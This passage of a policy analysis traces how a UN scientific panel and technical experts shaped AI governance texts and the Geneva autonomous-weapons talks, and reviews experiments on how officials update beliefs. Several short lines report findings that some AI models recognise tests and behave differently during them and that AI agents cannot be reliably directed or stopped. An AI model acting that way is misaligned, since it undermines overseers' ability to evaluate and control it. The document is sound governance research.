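| Chatbots that flatter their users have links to severe mental health harms | protecting children from "AI-related harms" | Softened, with no particular harm named |
| Little evidence shows which governance instruments work | "coherence and complementarity" among existing initiatives | Omitted |
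| Some models can recognise when they are being tested | None | Omitted |
| Nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions | None | Omitted |

### Why capacity got in and loss of control did not

The phrase "capacity, not access alone" is the best evidence that the Panel influenced the summary. The Panel had made the same distinction two months earlier, and the co-chairs had certainly received its report. But the claim of influence fails the test of prior demand, because governments already wanted capacity-building. Consultations on the Dialogue began in January 2026, a month before the Assembly appointed the Panel. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

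The consultations also produced more than 1,500 written submissions. With so many, almost any sentence in the summary would match a request in one of them, so similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* noted that it was unclear how, and how far, the organisers would use participants' suggestions about the Dialogue's design.

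Governments showed much less support for addressing loss of control. Three legal scholars read the national statements for *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and found that the recurring theme was universal access to AI technology, with very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. Few delegations discussed loss of control, so co-chairs summarising what they heard would have little basis for reporting convergence on it.

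That explanation is incomplete, because the co-chairs did report convergence on human rights. The same scholars found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the 134-member Group of 77 and China, and concluded that the subject divided governments. The co-chairs were evidently willing to describe a theme as common ground when many governments had not raised it. They may have treated human rights differently from loss of control because human rights is established UN language, whereas governments had left loss of control out of the resolution creating the Panel.

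The priorities of the Dialogue's co-chairs, Tammsaar and López, who would write the summary, probably mattered too. UN News interviewed them alongside the Panel's co-chairs just before the Dialogue, a few days after the Panel reported, in an article republished by allAfrica. Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Tammsaar and López were mainly worried about the divide between countries. Tammsaar said AI could be a "great equalizer", and that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. López said the divide was real.

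Tammsaar had also called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", IT-Online reported, but neither phrase is in the four points. The co-chairs probably left out some things they wanted themselves. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says they had to deliberate carefully to keep all member states on board. It also says the co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

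Campaigners did no better with specific proposals. In a joint report on the Dialogue, they asked the co-chairs to include "red lines" prohibiting biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, among other things, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four points contain no prohibitions.

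The Panel may have influenced discussion more than the negotiated text. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting held two weeks after the Dialogue. Some participants thought the Panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Dialogue abstract and its next steps unclear.

Experts could also present safety as a kind of capacity. An ITU article on the Dialogue, republished by eTrade for all, says developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting, and quotes a speaker who called the lack of "oversight capacity" one of the least-discussed AI divides. A government that cares mainly about capacity could ask for help testing models without first accepting that loss of control is likely. This would bring only the Panel's safety findings about what governments lack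 into UN texts, and it would not commit the companies building the systems to anything.

### AI in the September general debate

National leaders speak each year in the General Assembly's general debate. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The UN reported that control, accountability and equitable access were prominent themes.

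This is a large increase in attention but poor evidence of the Panel's influence, because many leaders would have mentioned AI even if the Panel had never existed. The earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost anything that has happened in AI since then could help explain the rise. In the weeks before the 2026 debate, leaders had also read about the attack on Hugging Face and heard people in the industry call for a slowdown.

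The count also treats all mentions alike. President Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" to control AI, or a sentence about jobs, disinformation or data centres, counts as much as a speech endorsing the Panel's findings would.

Even speeches that warned of catastrophe or extinction need not have come from the Panel. Shortly before the session, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Several Panel members were more cautious in public. At an event in New York on 21 September, Ressa complained that people described AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

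A better measure would be the number of speeches that cite the Panel or repeat one of its more specific findings, such as that some models can detect when they are being tested. The natural baseline would be September 2025, when the Panel had been created but had no members. Each speech would still show only what one government was prepared to say.

### The Russian draft in the Second Committee

On 24 November the Second Committee approved a draft whose stated purpose is to support the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Russia wrote it, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. According to 72news.ru, its 13 paragraphs affirm the UN's central role in global discussion of AI and call for respect for human rights at every stage of a system's use. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)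 that the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, asks for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The Russian news site Life.ru adds that it gives particular attention to digital inequality and to linguistic and cultural diversity.

Two of these subjects, the concentration of AI and the range of languages it serves, overlap with the Panel's findings, and a drafter could have cited those findings to support the relevant paragraphs. But these accounts describe political aims, and none mentions a figure, definition or conclusion from the Panel.

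The aims also predated the Panel's report. The Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in July 2024, and the resolution that created the Panel had already excluded military AI. Russia's draft is about the Panel as an institution, and Russia could have written nearly all of it without reading what the Panel had published.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian media reported 42 abstentions, but the UN's press release gave 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The UN's figure implies that 183 delegations took part, which better matches the turnout of 183 or 184 in two of the committee's other votes reported in the same article. On that figure, 43% of participating delegations supported the draft. The Assembly's plenary is due to consider it in December.

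Brazil, China and India voted in favour. So did Mexico, although it asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. The objections, as EconoTimes reports them, had little to do with science:

- **United States:** the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- **European Union:** it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance.
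- **United Kingdom:** the vote showed that the text did not have consensus.
- **Canada, Australia and New Zealand:** their concerns were mainly procedural.

Zambia abstained, saying that developing countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Russia replied to its critics that the draft did not duplicate existing processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology.

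A text supporting a scientific body could divide governments because they were also voting on Russia's wording and on when to settle it. Britain had supported the Panel in February but was now among the objectors. The draft's 79 supporters were far fewer than the 117 governments that had voted to appoint the Panel's members, but this does not mean that the Panel lost 38 supporters in nine months.

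When the European Union complained about timing, the separate process it had in mind was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. A resolution passed in December 2026 would let its supporters cite its wording on monopolisation and access as agreed language in that review, before the other side had negotiated anything. Opponents could answer that a text 57 governments voted against is hardly agreed language, and they made that argument easier by forcing a recorded vote.

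If the Panel's most prominent supporters in the Assembly all belong to one bloc, governments in the other bloc may begin to associate the Panel with the first bloc's demands, whatever the Panel's members write. More evidence would not help much, because nobody opposed the draft on the ground that the Panel's findings were wrong.

### What the United States and China agreed

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a direct communication channel for AI incidents, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report. This was the clearest practical step on AI incidents that autumn, and it was taken outside the UN. The two countries also agreed to begin a dialogue on how AI is developing and on its dangers and benefits. In earlier talks they had discussed notifying each other of incidents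 serious enough to affect national security, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other.

Infostart published its report on 26 September, three days after Altman, Amodei and Bengio asked the Security Council for better reporting of incidents. The two governments were already discussing notification before that request and before the Panel's brief of 21 September, so the timing is not enough to credit either one.

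Infostart connects the agreement with recent calls for closer talks between Washington and Beijing, including one from Guterres, but it names no scientist, report or briefing as the source of the idea. Experts may well have suggested the idea earlier in private advice to one of the governments, and the public accounts would not show this.

The arrangement also falls short of the wide sharing of incident reports that the Panel's findings support. A channel between two governments could cover most leading developers, but it would not by itself help Australia, which found an OpenAI agent in one of its government's systems. If the two powers keep the national-security threshold, they may also never report near misses. However, they were able to move faster because they did not need wording that nearly two hundred governments would accept.

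### What would count as influence in 2027

The next opportunity to put the Panel's findings into an agreed text comes with the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must also hold the consultations on "common understandings" that the 2025 resolution requires. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, as the Center on International Cooperation explains. Unlike the 2026 summary, it will need governments' agreement.

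The Panel must present its findings at each Dialogue, but its next annual report is also due in May. If it again appears only a few days before the meeting, delegates will have little time to obtain new instructions. The Panel's thematic briefs could arrive sooner. Tanner and colleagues list planned briefs on child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work. The child safety brief is probably the most likely to affect the text, because the co-chairs have already described the subject as common ground and governments lack detail on what to do. Its influence will also be the hardest to establish, since G7 leaders called for protections for minors in June 2026, before the Panel had published anything.

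Wording on loss of control would be easier to trace to the Panel because so few governments have asked for it. The table shows how strongly different phrases would indicate the Panel's influence if they appeared in the common understandings.

| Wording in the 2027 text | Other possible sources | Evidence of the Panel's influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | The Assembly's resolution of March 2024 | None |
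| "Takes note of" the Panel's report | Standard UN drafting | None, since it only acknowledges the report |
| Capacity as well as access | The 2026 summary and many governments | Weak |
| Sharing reports of serious AI incidents | Company heads, the US–China talks | Weak |
| Some AI systems behave differently during safety tests | The International AI Safety Report | Fairly strong for experts in general, weaker for the Panel |
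| People cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system | Few, if any | Strong |

Incident reporting ranks low because so many people have proposed it. Around the time of the Geneva Dialogue, the ICRC and the GCSP hosted a discussion of a study comparing eight powers, including the United States, China and India. According to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's Geneva office, the study found that these powers converged on incident reporting and on evaluating models before release. If either idea enters the 2027 text, at least four groups of experts could plausibly claim credit.

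The Panel's three verbs are much more distinctive. If they appeared in a draft, a researcher would still have to check whether a government had proposed them and whether it had cited the Panel. Where they appeared in the text would also matter. A preamble that repeated the definition would show that the Panel had supplied some words. If governments also agreed that developers should show they can stop an agent before releasing it, the finding would have affected what governments expect companies to do.

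Nobody could make these checks from the final text alone. If the 2027 co-chairs publish their drafts, as the UN mostly did in 2025, and include governments' written comments, outsiders can see whether a sentence about control was never proposed, or was proposed and then removed. The Dialogue's present mandate provides for only one more meeting, so the co-chairs' text may be the only one of its kind that the Dialogue produces.

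## Technical experts in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have taken technical advice on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, nine years before the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. In September 2026 the GGE, the CCW's working body on these weapons, agreed on elements for a possible "instrument", which could be a treaty or something weaker. Many of the drafts and the experts' papers are public, so readers can trace a technical idea through several versions and often see who removed it.

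### From invited speakers to side events

The first talks, from 2014 to 2016, were informal meetings with invited speakers. Few delegates knew much about autonomous weapons, according to the International Institute for Peace's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained autonomy to them and answered many questions. A briefer from the AI company DeepMind got 30 minutes and decided that was too little to justify the journey. There was no draft text yet, so a good explanation could affect how delegates thought about the subject but not the wording of an agreement.

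Governments set up the GGE at the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and it first met in 2017. Experts then came to rely on three other routes: joining a national delegation, submitting a working paper, and holding a side event (a separate meeting in the same building, before the session or at lunchtime).

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five working papers for 2026, one each from Egypt, Türkiye, the chair, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association, a non-governmental group. On four mornings during the last session, UNIDIR ran workshops in which delegates applied the law to realistic combat scenarios. A delegate could work through a case at 8.30 and use it in the debate later that morning.

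The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also consulted observers directly, taking them through his latest changes in an online meeting on 28 January 2026, as Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But campaigners had no access to the informal consultations held on two evenings that March, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

### The main sources of advice

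The ICRC has come closest to drafting the negotiated text. It is an authority on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, and it usually offers exact wording. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations spent part of a Friday in September 2025 on the ICRC's suggested language about the weapons' "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contained two finished provisions, numbered to fit into the chair's draft.

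Research institutes have mostly supplied ways of thinking through the problem. In 2020 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* with the ICRC, which divided human control into practical measures, such as restricting where and for how long a weapon operates. In March 2026 SIPRI and Canada's defence department briefed delegates on procurement, when armies specify how people will interact with a weapon. UNIDIR has mainly contributed its combat scenarios and a field manual on applying IHL to autonomous weapons.

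Individual scientists have had more effect on public attention than on drafts. Russell, Yann LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed an open letter against AI weapons, which gained over 22,000 endorsers, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Engineers can also influence the text through a government. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a Brazilian paper that drew on a standard from IEEE, the engineers' association.

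Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners founded in 2013, counts supportive states, briefs delegates on procedure and proposes line edits. Its *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked governments to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section on a weapon's life cycle, so that testing and similar measures could become obligations too. Campaigners also write many of the public accounts of the talks, including Acheson's and Varella's. Those accounts are detailed, but their authors want a treaty and tend to present deletions as setbacks.

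### Human control or human judgement

The argument about people's role began with two rival phrases. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the American delegate offered it as a model at the first expert meeting in 2014, according to *What happened at the UN killer robot debate*. Article 36, a British campaign group, had proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 and seems to be the earliest expert source for that phrase.

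A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and then do nothing more, whereas control suggests that somebody can still direct or stop it.

In 2019 governments adopted 11 guiding principles that avoided both phrases. They referred to "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. They also said that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and this sentence lasted. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of the chair's draft dated 18 December, said almost the same about "responsibility and accountability". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

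The December text also combined the rival phrases in its call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella reported that in March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak. The chair's July draft kept "human judgement and control" and listed four measures for putting it into practice.

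On 4 September, the last official day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but they seem not to have done so. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate referred that day to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. In den Bosch used the same order when he presented the result a week later. If that is the adopted wording, only the judgement has to be human, and a government could argue that software may supply some of the control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless summarised the text as requiring human control. Türkiye read it more narrowly, stating for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

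Article 36 passes two of the four tests of influence, timing and access. It does only moderately well on wording, because the text kept "control" but dropped "meaningful". It fails on prior demand, since most governments had been asking for human control for years before in den Bosch wrote his first draft. Some of them had probably learned the phrase from campaigners, but by then it was their own position. The word "judgement" originally came from a government.

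The ICRC has a better claim to the details. In 2021 it recommended limits on the types of target and on the "duration, geographical scope and scale of use". The GGE's 2023 report used nearly the same words, and under the December 2025 text states were to restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The ICRC's proposal came first, its wording is distinctive, and every delegation had access to it. It is harder to rule out that governments already wanted these limits, because they had already discussed limits on time and area. Even so, this is probably the clearest case in the weapons talks of experts supplying language that governments agreed to.

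Governments accepted the ICRC's description of control but not the two rules that would have limited armies most. The first would have restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's reason was technical as well as legal. A bus carrying troops is a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military object. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained this restriction, but the July draft did not. The July draft also lacked the second rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC asked for both in August, and no published account suggests that governments added either.

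### Predictability

Engineers distinguish four properties that diplomats often confuse. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does this consistently. It is explainable if people can find out why it selected a target, and traceable if records let them reconstruct what happened. A weapon might pass every test on a firing range and still be unpredictable in a city, where it encounters objects that its developers never tested it on.

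By 2016, the ICRC was treating predictability as part of human control. Ten years later, governments twice added the four properties to the text and then removed them.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rolling text before December 2025 | Effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" |
| 18 December 2025 | Effects must be "adequately anticipated and controlled" |
| July 2026 | All four properties back, in a separate paragraph |
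| 3 September 2026 | Kept, with the terms clarified |
| Adopted text | All four removed |

Outside experts may have contributed to the return of the four terms. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion in January and asked the chair to restore the old sentence. Acheson reported that other participants in the consultation made similar requests. The terms were back by July. The request passes the tests of timing, wording and access, but it fails the test of prior demand because the terms came from an earlier draft that governments had already discussed. The chair may have concluded on his own that he had cut too much.

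In den Bosch presented his last full revision of the text on 3 September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some delegations did not think certain terms in one paragraph were agreed concepts in international humanitarian law or had a shared meaning. He had kept the terms because many other delegations considered the paragraph very important, and he had added an explanation of what the terms required. Several delegations said they could accept the text. South Korea's delegate said the group had reached its destination, while Switzerland called the text a minimum and warned against diluting it further.

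US and Russian diplomats objected to parts of the document and spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave the room. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", as well as a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified. Each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that let the group finish in the early hours of 5 September and date its agreement 4 September.

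Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version omits explainability, traceability and all references to design and development. That version also narrows the relevant law from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

The ICRC had told every delegation in August that the predictability requirements were essential, but this made no difference once two governments that could block consensus wanted them removed. The only experts still in the room had come with government delegations, and the delegations making the cuts had the largest teams.

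Some of the idea survived in legal language. The December and July drafts prohibited using these weapons if their effects in an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Türkiye's delegate referred to the paragraph containing this rule on the last afternoon. In den Bosch later said that the adopted measures were based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

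Military lawyers are used to asking whether a commander can foresee the effects of an attack. "Explainable" would be a much harder standard for an AI weapon to meet, because developers often cannot say exactly why a neural network classified an object as it did. The public record does not show whether the United States and Russia objected to the four terms because the terms were vague, as the chair's remarks suggest, or because a clear version would have ruled out weapons the two countries want.

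### Biased data and weapons that change

The subject of bias met less resistance in the talks. A targeting system trained mainly on images from one region may mistake a farmer's tools for weapons in another. UNIDIR's 2018 primer on algorithmic bias in weapons seems to be among the earliest expert papers on the subject written for these talks.

The December 2025 text asked states to prevent and mitigate, as far as possible, "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". Acheson wrote that In den Bosch had removed a reference to AI models so that governments would not look for bias only there. The text also covered automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Some observers wanted the text to connect bias with the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, since a biased system might fail to tell them apart.

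Armenia's delegate welcomed the safeguards on bias in the 3 September draft, and Human Rights Watch does not mention bias among the final cuts, so the safeguards probably survived. The military powers had little to lose from them, because the December version said that states "should" act "as much as possible", and no army wants a weapon that hits the wrong target. UNIDIR can claim some credit for bringing the subject to diplomats early, but "bias in data sets" is ordinary language in AI research and could have come from almost anyone.

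Weapons that change after deployment are harder to regulate. Some continue to learn in the field. Under the December text, the system must not "significantly" modify a weapon's mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Developers may also update a weapon's software, so the text included a request that states review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies or attacks targets.

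Observers found gaps in both provisions. Acheson reports that some objected to "significantly", which would let a weapon make smaller changes on its own. Others pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, so users should get new training and technical support with new versions. In September the chair switched to "material" throughout because he found words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. Lawyers are familiar with "material", but engineers cannot tell from it how far a model's behaviour may shift before it must be tested again.

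Türkiye then recorded its understanding that the paragraph on mission parameters still allowed a weapon to act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within limits that a person had approved. China had listed "evolution", meaning a weapon's ability to learn and exceed human expectations, among the defining features of such systems in a 2018 working paper, so outside experts can't claim to have put this subject on the agenda.

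### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE asked the Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus what the group should do next. By September, 76 states wanted to begin negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

Support was broader in New York, where the First Committee's October resolution calling for negotiations passed by 163 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Governments that voted for the resolution endorsed negotiations in principle but did not necessarily accept a binding treaty or a deadline.

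Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted governments to finish within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

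Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day because it wanted observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, to speak only at the end. No other state supported it. Its objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, The News International reported, which left less time for substantive discussion. The campaigners had asked governments to ensure that civil society could take part throughout, arguing that independent expertise had been essential to the talks. One government could therefore keep that expertise out of the debate for as long as it was willing to delay the talks.

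Reports differ on how many states wanted binding rules. The News International put the number at nearly 100, while The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, said more than 100 had called for new law. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Reports also conflict on France and Germany. The Guardian listed both among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but IBTimes UK, citing NPR, placed them among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules.

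Delegates reached a compromise shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The GGE has two years to "elaborate" ("develop" in some reports) an instrument by consensus. According to A News, it will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

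At the previous Review Conference, in 2021, governments had already agreed to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" (quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*, 2021). In 2026 they kept the verb "elaborate" but applied it to an "instrument" instead of "possible measures". This is a small amount of progress for five years.

### Whether technical debate brought agreement closer

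Experts arguably supplied much of the text's vocabulary and structure, while governments decided its legal force. The limits on time, area and targets, the measures on bias and the division of a weapon's life into stages all resemble expert work. Governments argued separately over the words that determined how far they would commit themselves. In den Bosch deleted one paragraph, on manufacturing and related matters, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Türkiye said it understood "must" to mean only what each state's existing obligations required. Technical expertise could not have settled these disputes or the later one over "negotiate".

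This account gives the experts slightly too much credit, because governments also removed technical vocabulary. Governments probably kept the wording on bias and removed the wording on predictability, although experts had argued for both, most likely because armies mostly wanted to do what the wording on bias called for anyway. According to Articles of War, a law blog published at the US military academy at West Point, the final report does little more than restate existing IHL. If that is right, experts had most success in explaining how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and much less in adding rules.

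The opposing view is that technical debate gave unwilling governments a respectable reason to wait. By 2021 diplomats had spent eight years on legal, operational and technical questions, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel still prevented a majority from opening negotiations. The definition alone took a great deal of time. In the December 2025 text, the chair added "functionally", changed "user" to "operator", replaced "death" with "loss of life" and restored "identify" to the list of things an autonomous weapon does. On 3 September 2026 he was still asking delegations to leave the definition alone because it might change again. Stop Killer Robots had seen this danger and advised states to save any further work on definitions for the treaty negotiations.

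A SIPRI researcher partly supports this view in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, which lists policymakers' difficulty conceptualising their concerns among the reasons for slow progress. The article also cites distrust between states and a debate that treated a binding treaty as the only option worth discussing. Better technical briefings could help with the first problem but would do little about the other two.

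Events between September and November provide the best available check on whether the lack of a definition was the main obstacle to a treaty. In September the group agreed on what it called a characterisation of autonomous weapons. The chair recorded that it depended on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A weapon with a fully autonomous mode would therefore count even if its crew normally fired it by hand. If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, opposition should have softened after that, but ten weeks later the United States and Russia still opposed binding rules.

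Russia's stated reasons had never depended on a definition. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could have big advantages, and that each state should choose its own methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government with that position would not need an unresolved technical question to block a treaty, although one might help.

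The check is imperfect because governments left themselves room to reopen the definition. The adopted paragraph is without prejudice to future understandings, and Türkiye called it merely descriptive. Technical ambiguity also clearly helped opponents in one way. Without saying that they wanted unpredictable weapons, some delegations could object that terms such as "predictable" lacked a shared legal meaning. The argument that technical debate causes delay therefore explains the loss of some wording better than it explains the absence of a treaty.

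Long discussion may also have helped the treaty's supporters. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The number was just over 40 at the start of the March 2026 session, passed 70 by the end of that week, and reached 76 in September. A detailed draft gave these governments a specific text to endorse. But a group of African states joined during that week in March, so coordination between governments probably explains more of the increase than anything an expert said.

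Austria told the preparatory meeting that only work towards a concrete outcome, not another mandate for discussion, would solve the problems left over from the GGE's last week. The new mandate partly meets this demand by naming an instrument and a date. It also gives experts a more useful job than defining autonomy again. They could, for example, propose a test for "predictable" that military lawyers and engineers would both accept, which would make it harder to delete the word on the grounds that it has no agreed meaning. A government that objected to the test would then have to say how much unpredictability it would accept.

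## What experiments and older treaty talks show about expert advice

Nobody can rerun the weapons talks without the ICRC to see which limits governments would still have agreed to. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which officials hear from an expert. The other officials then show roughly what those who heard from the expert would have done otherwise. There seems to be no published trial that briefed diplomats and then followed their proposals through a negotiation, but researchers have run trials with mayors, civil servants and legislators, and one with climate negotiators. Experiments are short, so the ozone and nuclear test ban treaties are also useful for seeing how technical results became rules over many years.

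### Mayors who could act on the evidence

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for incoming mayors. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters, which make people more likely to pay local taxes, and did not invite another 937. A local presenter explained the research without jargon, showed a sample letter and answered questions. Each mayor who attended left with a printed brief.

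Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32% of the uninvited group used reminders, and attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so inviting a mayor raised adoption by about four points on average. Organisers of diplomatic briefings can probably expect an effect nearer four points, because they can't make ambassadors attend.

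The result may not carry over to the UN, because a Brazilian mayor can simply order the letters, while a delegate needs new instructions and then the agreement of other governments. The nearest UN equivalent to the mayor's decision is a sentence in a national statement, which one mission can change without asking other countries. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the policy was cheap and uncontroversial, and they cannot rule out that a recommendation without any research would have worked as well.

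A more encouraging finding for people who brief missions is that the municipalities' tax officials also ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters, although the session was for mayors. The information evidently spread within town halls, perhaps because the mayors took the brief back to their offices. A delegate would have the harder task of passing it up to a ministry that may not have asked for it.

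### How officials weigh a new finding

Other experiments have measured an earlier step, whether officials change their minds at all. In the standard statistical model, a person who learns of a new result moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

The weight k, which lies between 0 and 1, is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old estimate divided by the sum of the variances of the old estimate and the new result. Suppose a delegate believes that AI agents ignore their operators' instructions in 10% of test runs, and a study finds 30%. If both figures are equally uncertain, k is one half and she should move to 20%. If the study's variance is three times hers, k is one quarter and she should move only to 15%.

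Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared 400 people with this model, recruiting most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid organisation staff. Respondents estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, then saw hypothetical study results that were randomly better or worse than their estimates, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals.

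People changed their expectations more in response to good news than bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. These two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the model implies, and to state a range that is 31% too narrow. Policymakers updated with no more bias than researchers, but they began with higher and more confident expectations, despite knowing less about the programmes.

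In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that the officials had no general preference for good news. About a quarter of them did not change their estimates. The others gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight.

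Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Telling a delegate that "the researchers tested this on 31 long tasks" may therefore help more than giving a statistical range. However, the respondents in this study were giving private estimates about school programmes, not defending a national position or amending a draft.

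The one experiment with negotiators suggests that this matters. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators. Each policymaker estimated the probability that global warming by 2100 would fall into each of four ranges. The researchers then showed everyone the forecasts of 30 climate models for a specified emissions path and asked them to estimate the probabilities again, assuming emissions followed that path. They randomly varied only the chart used to show the forecasts.

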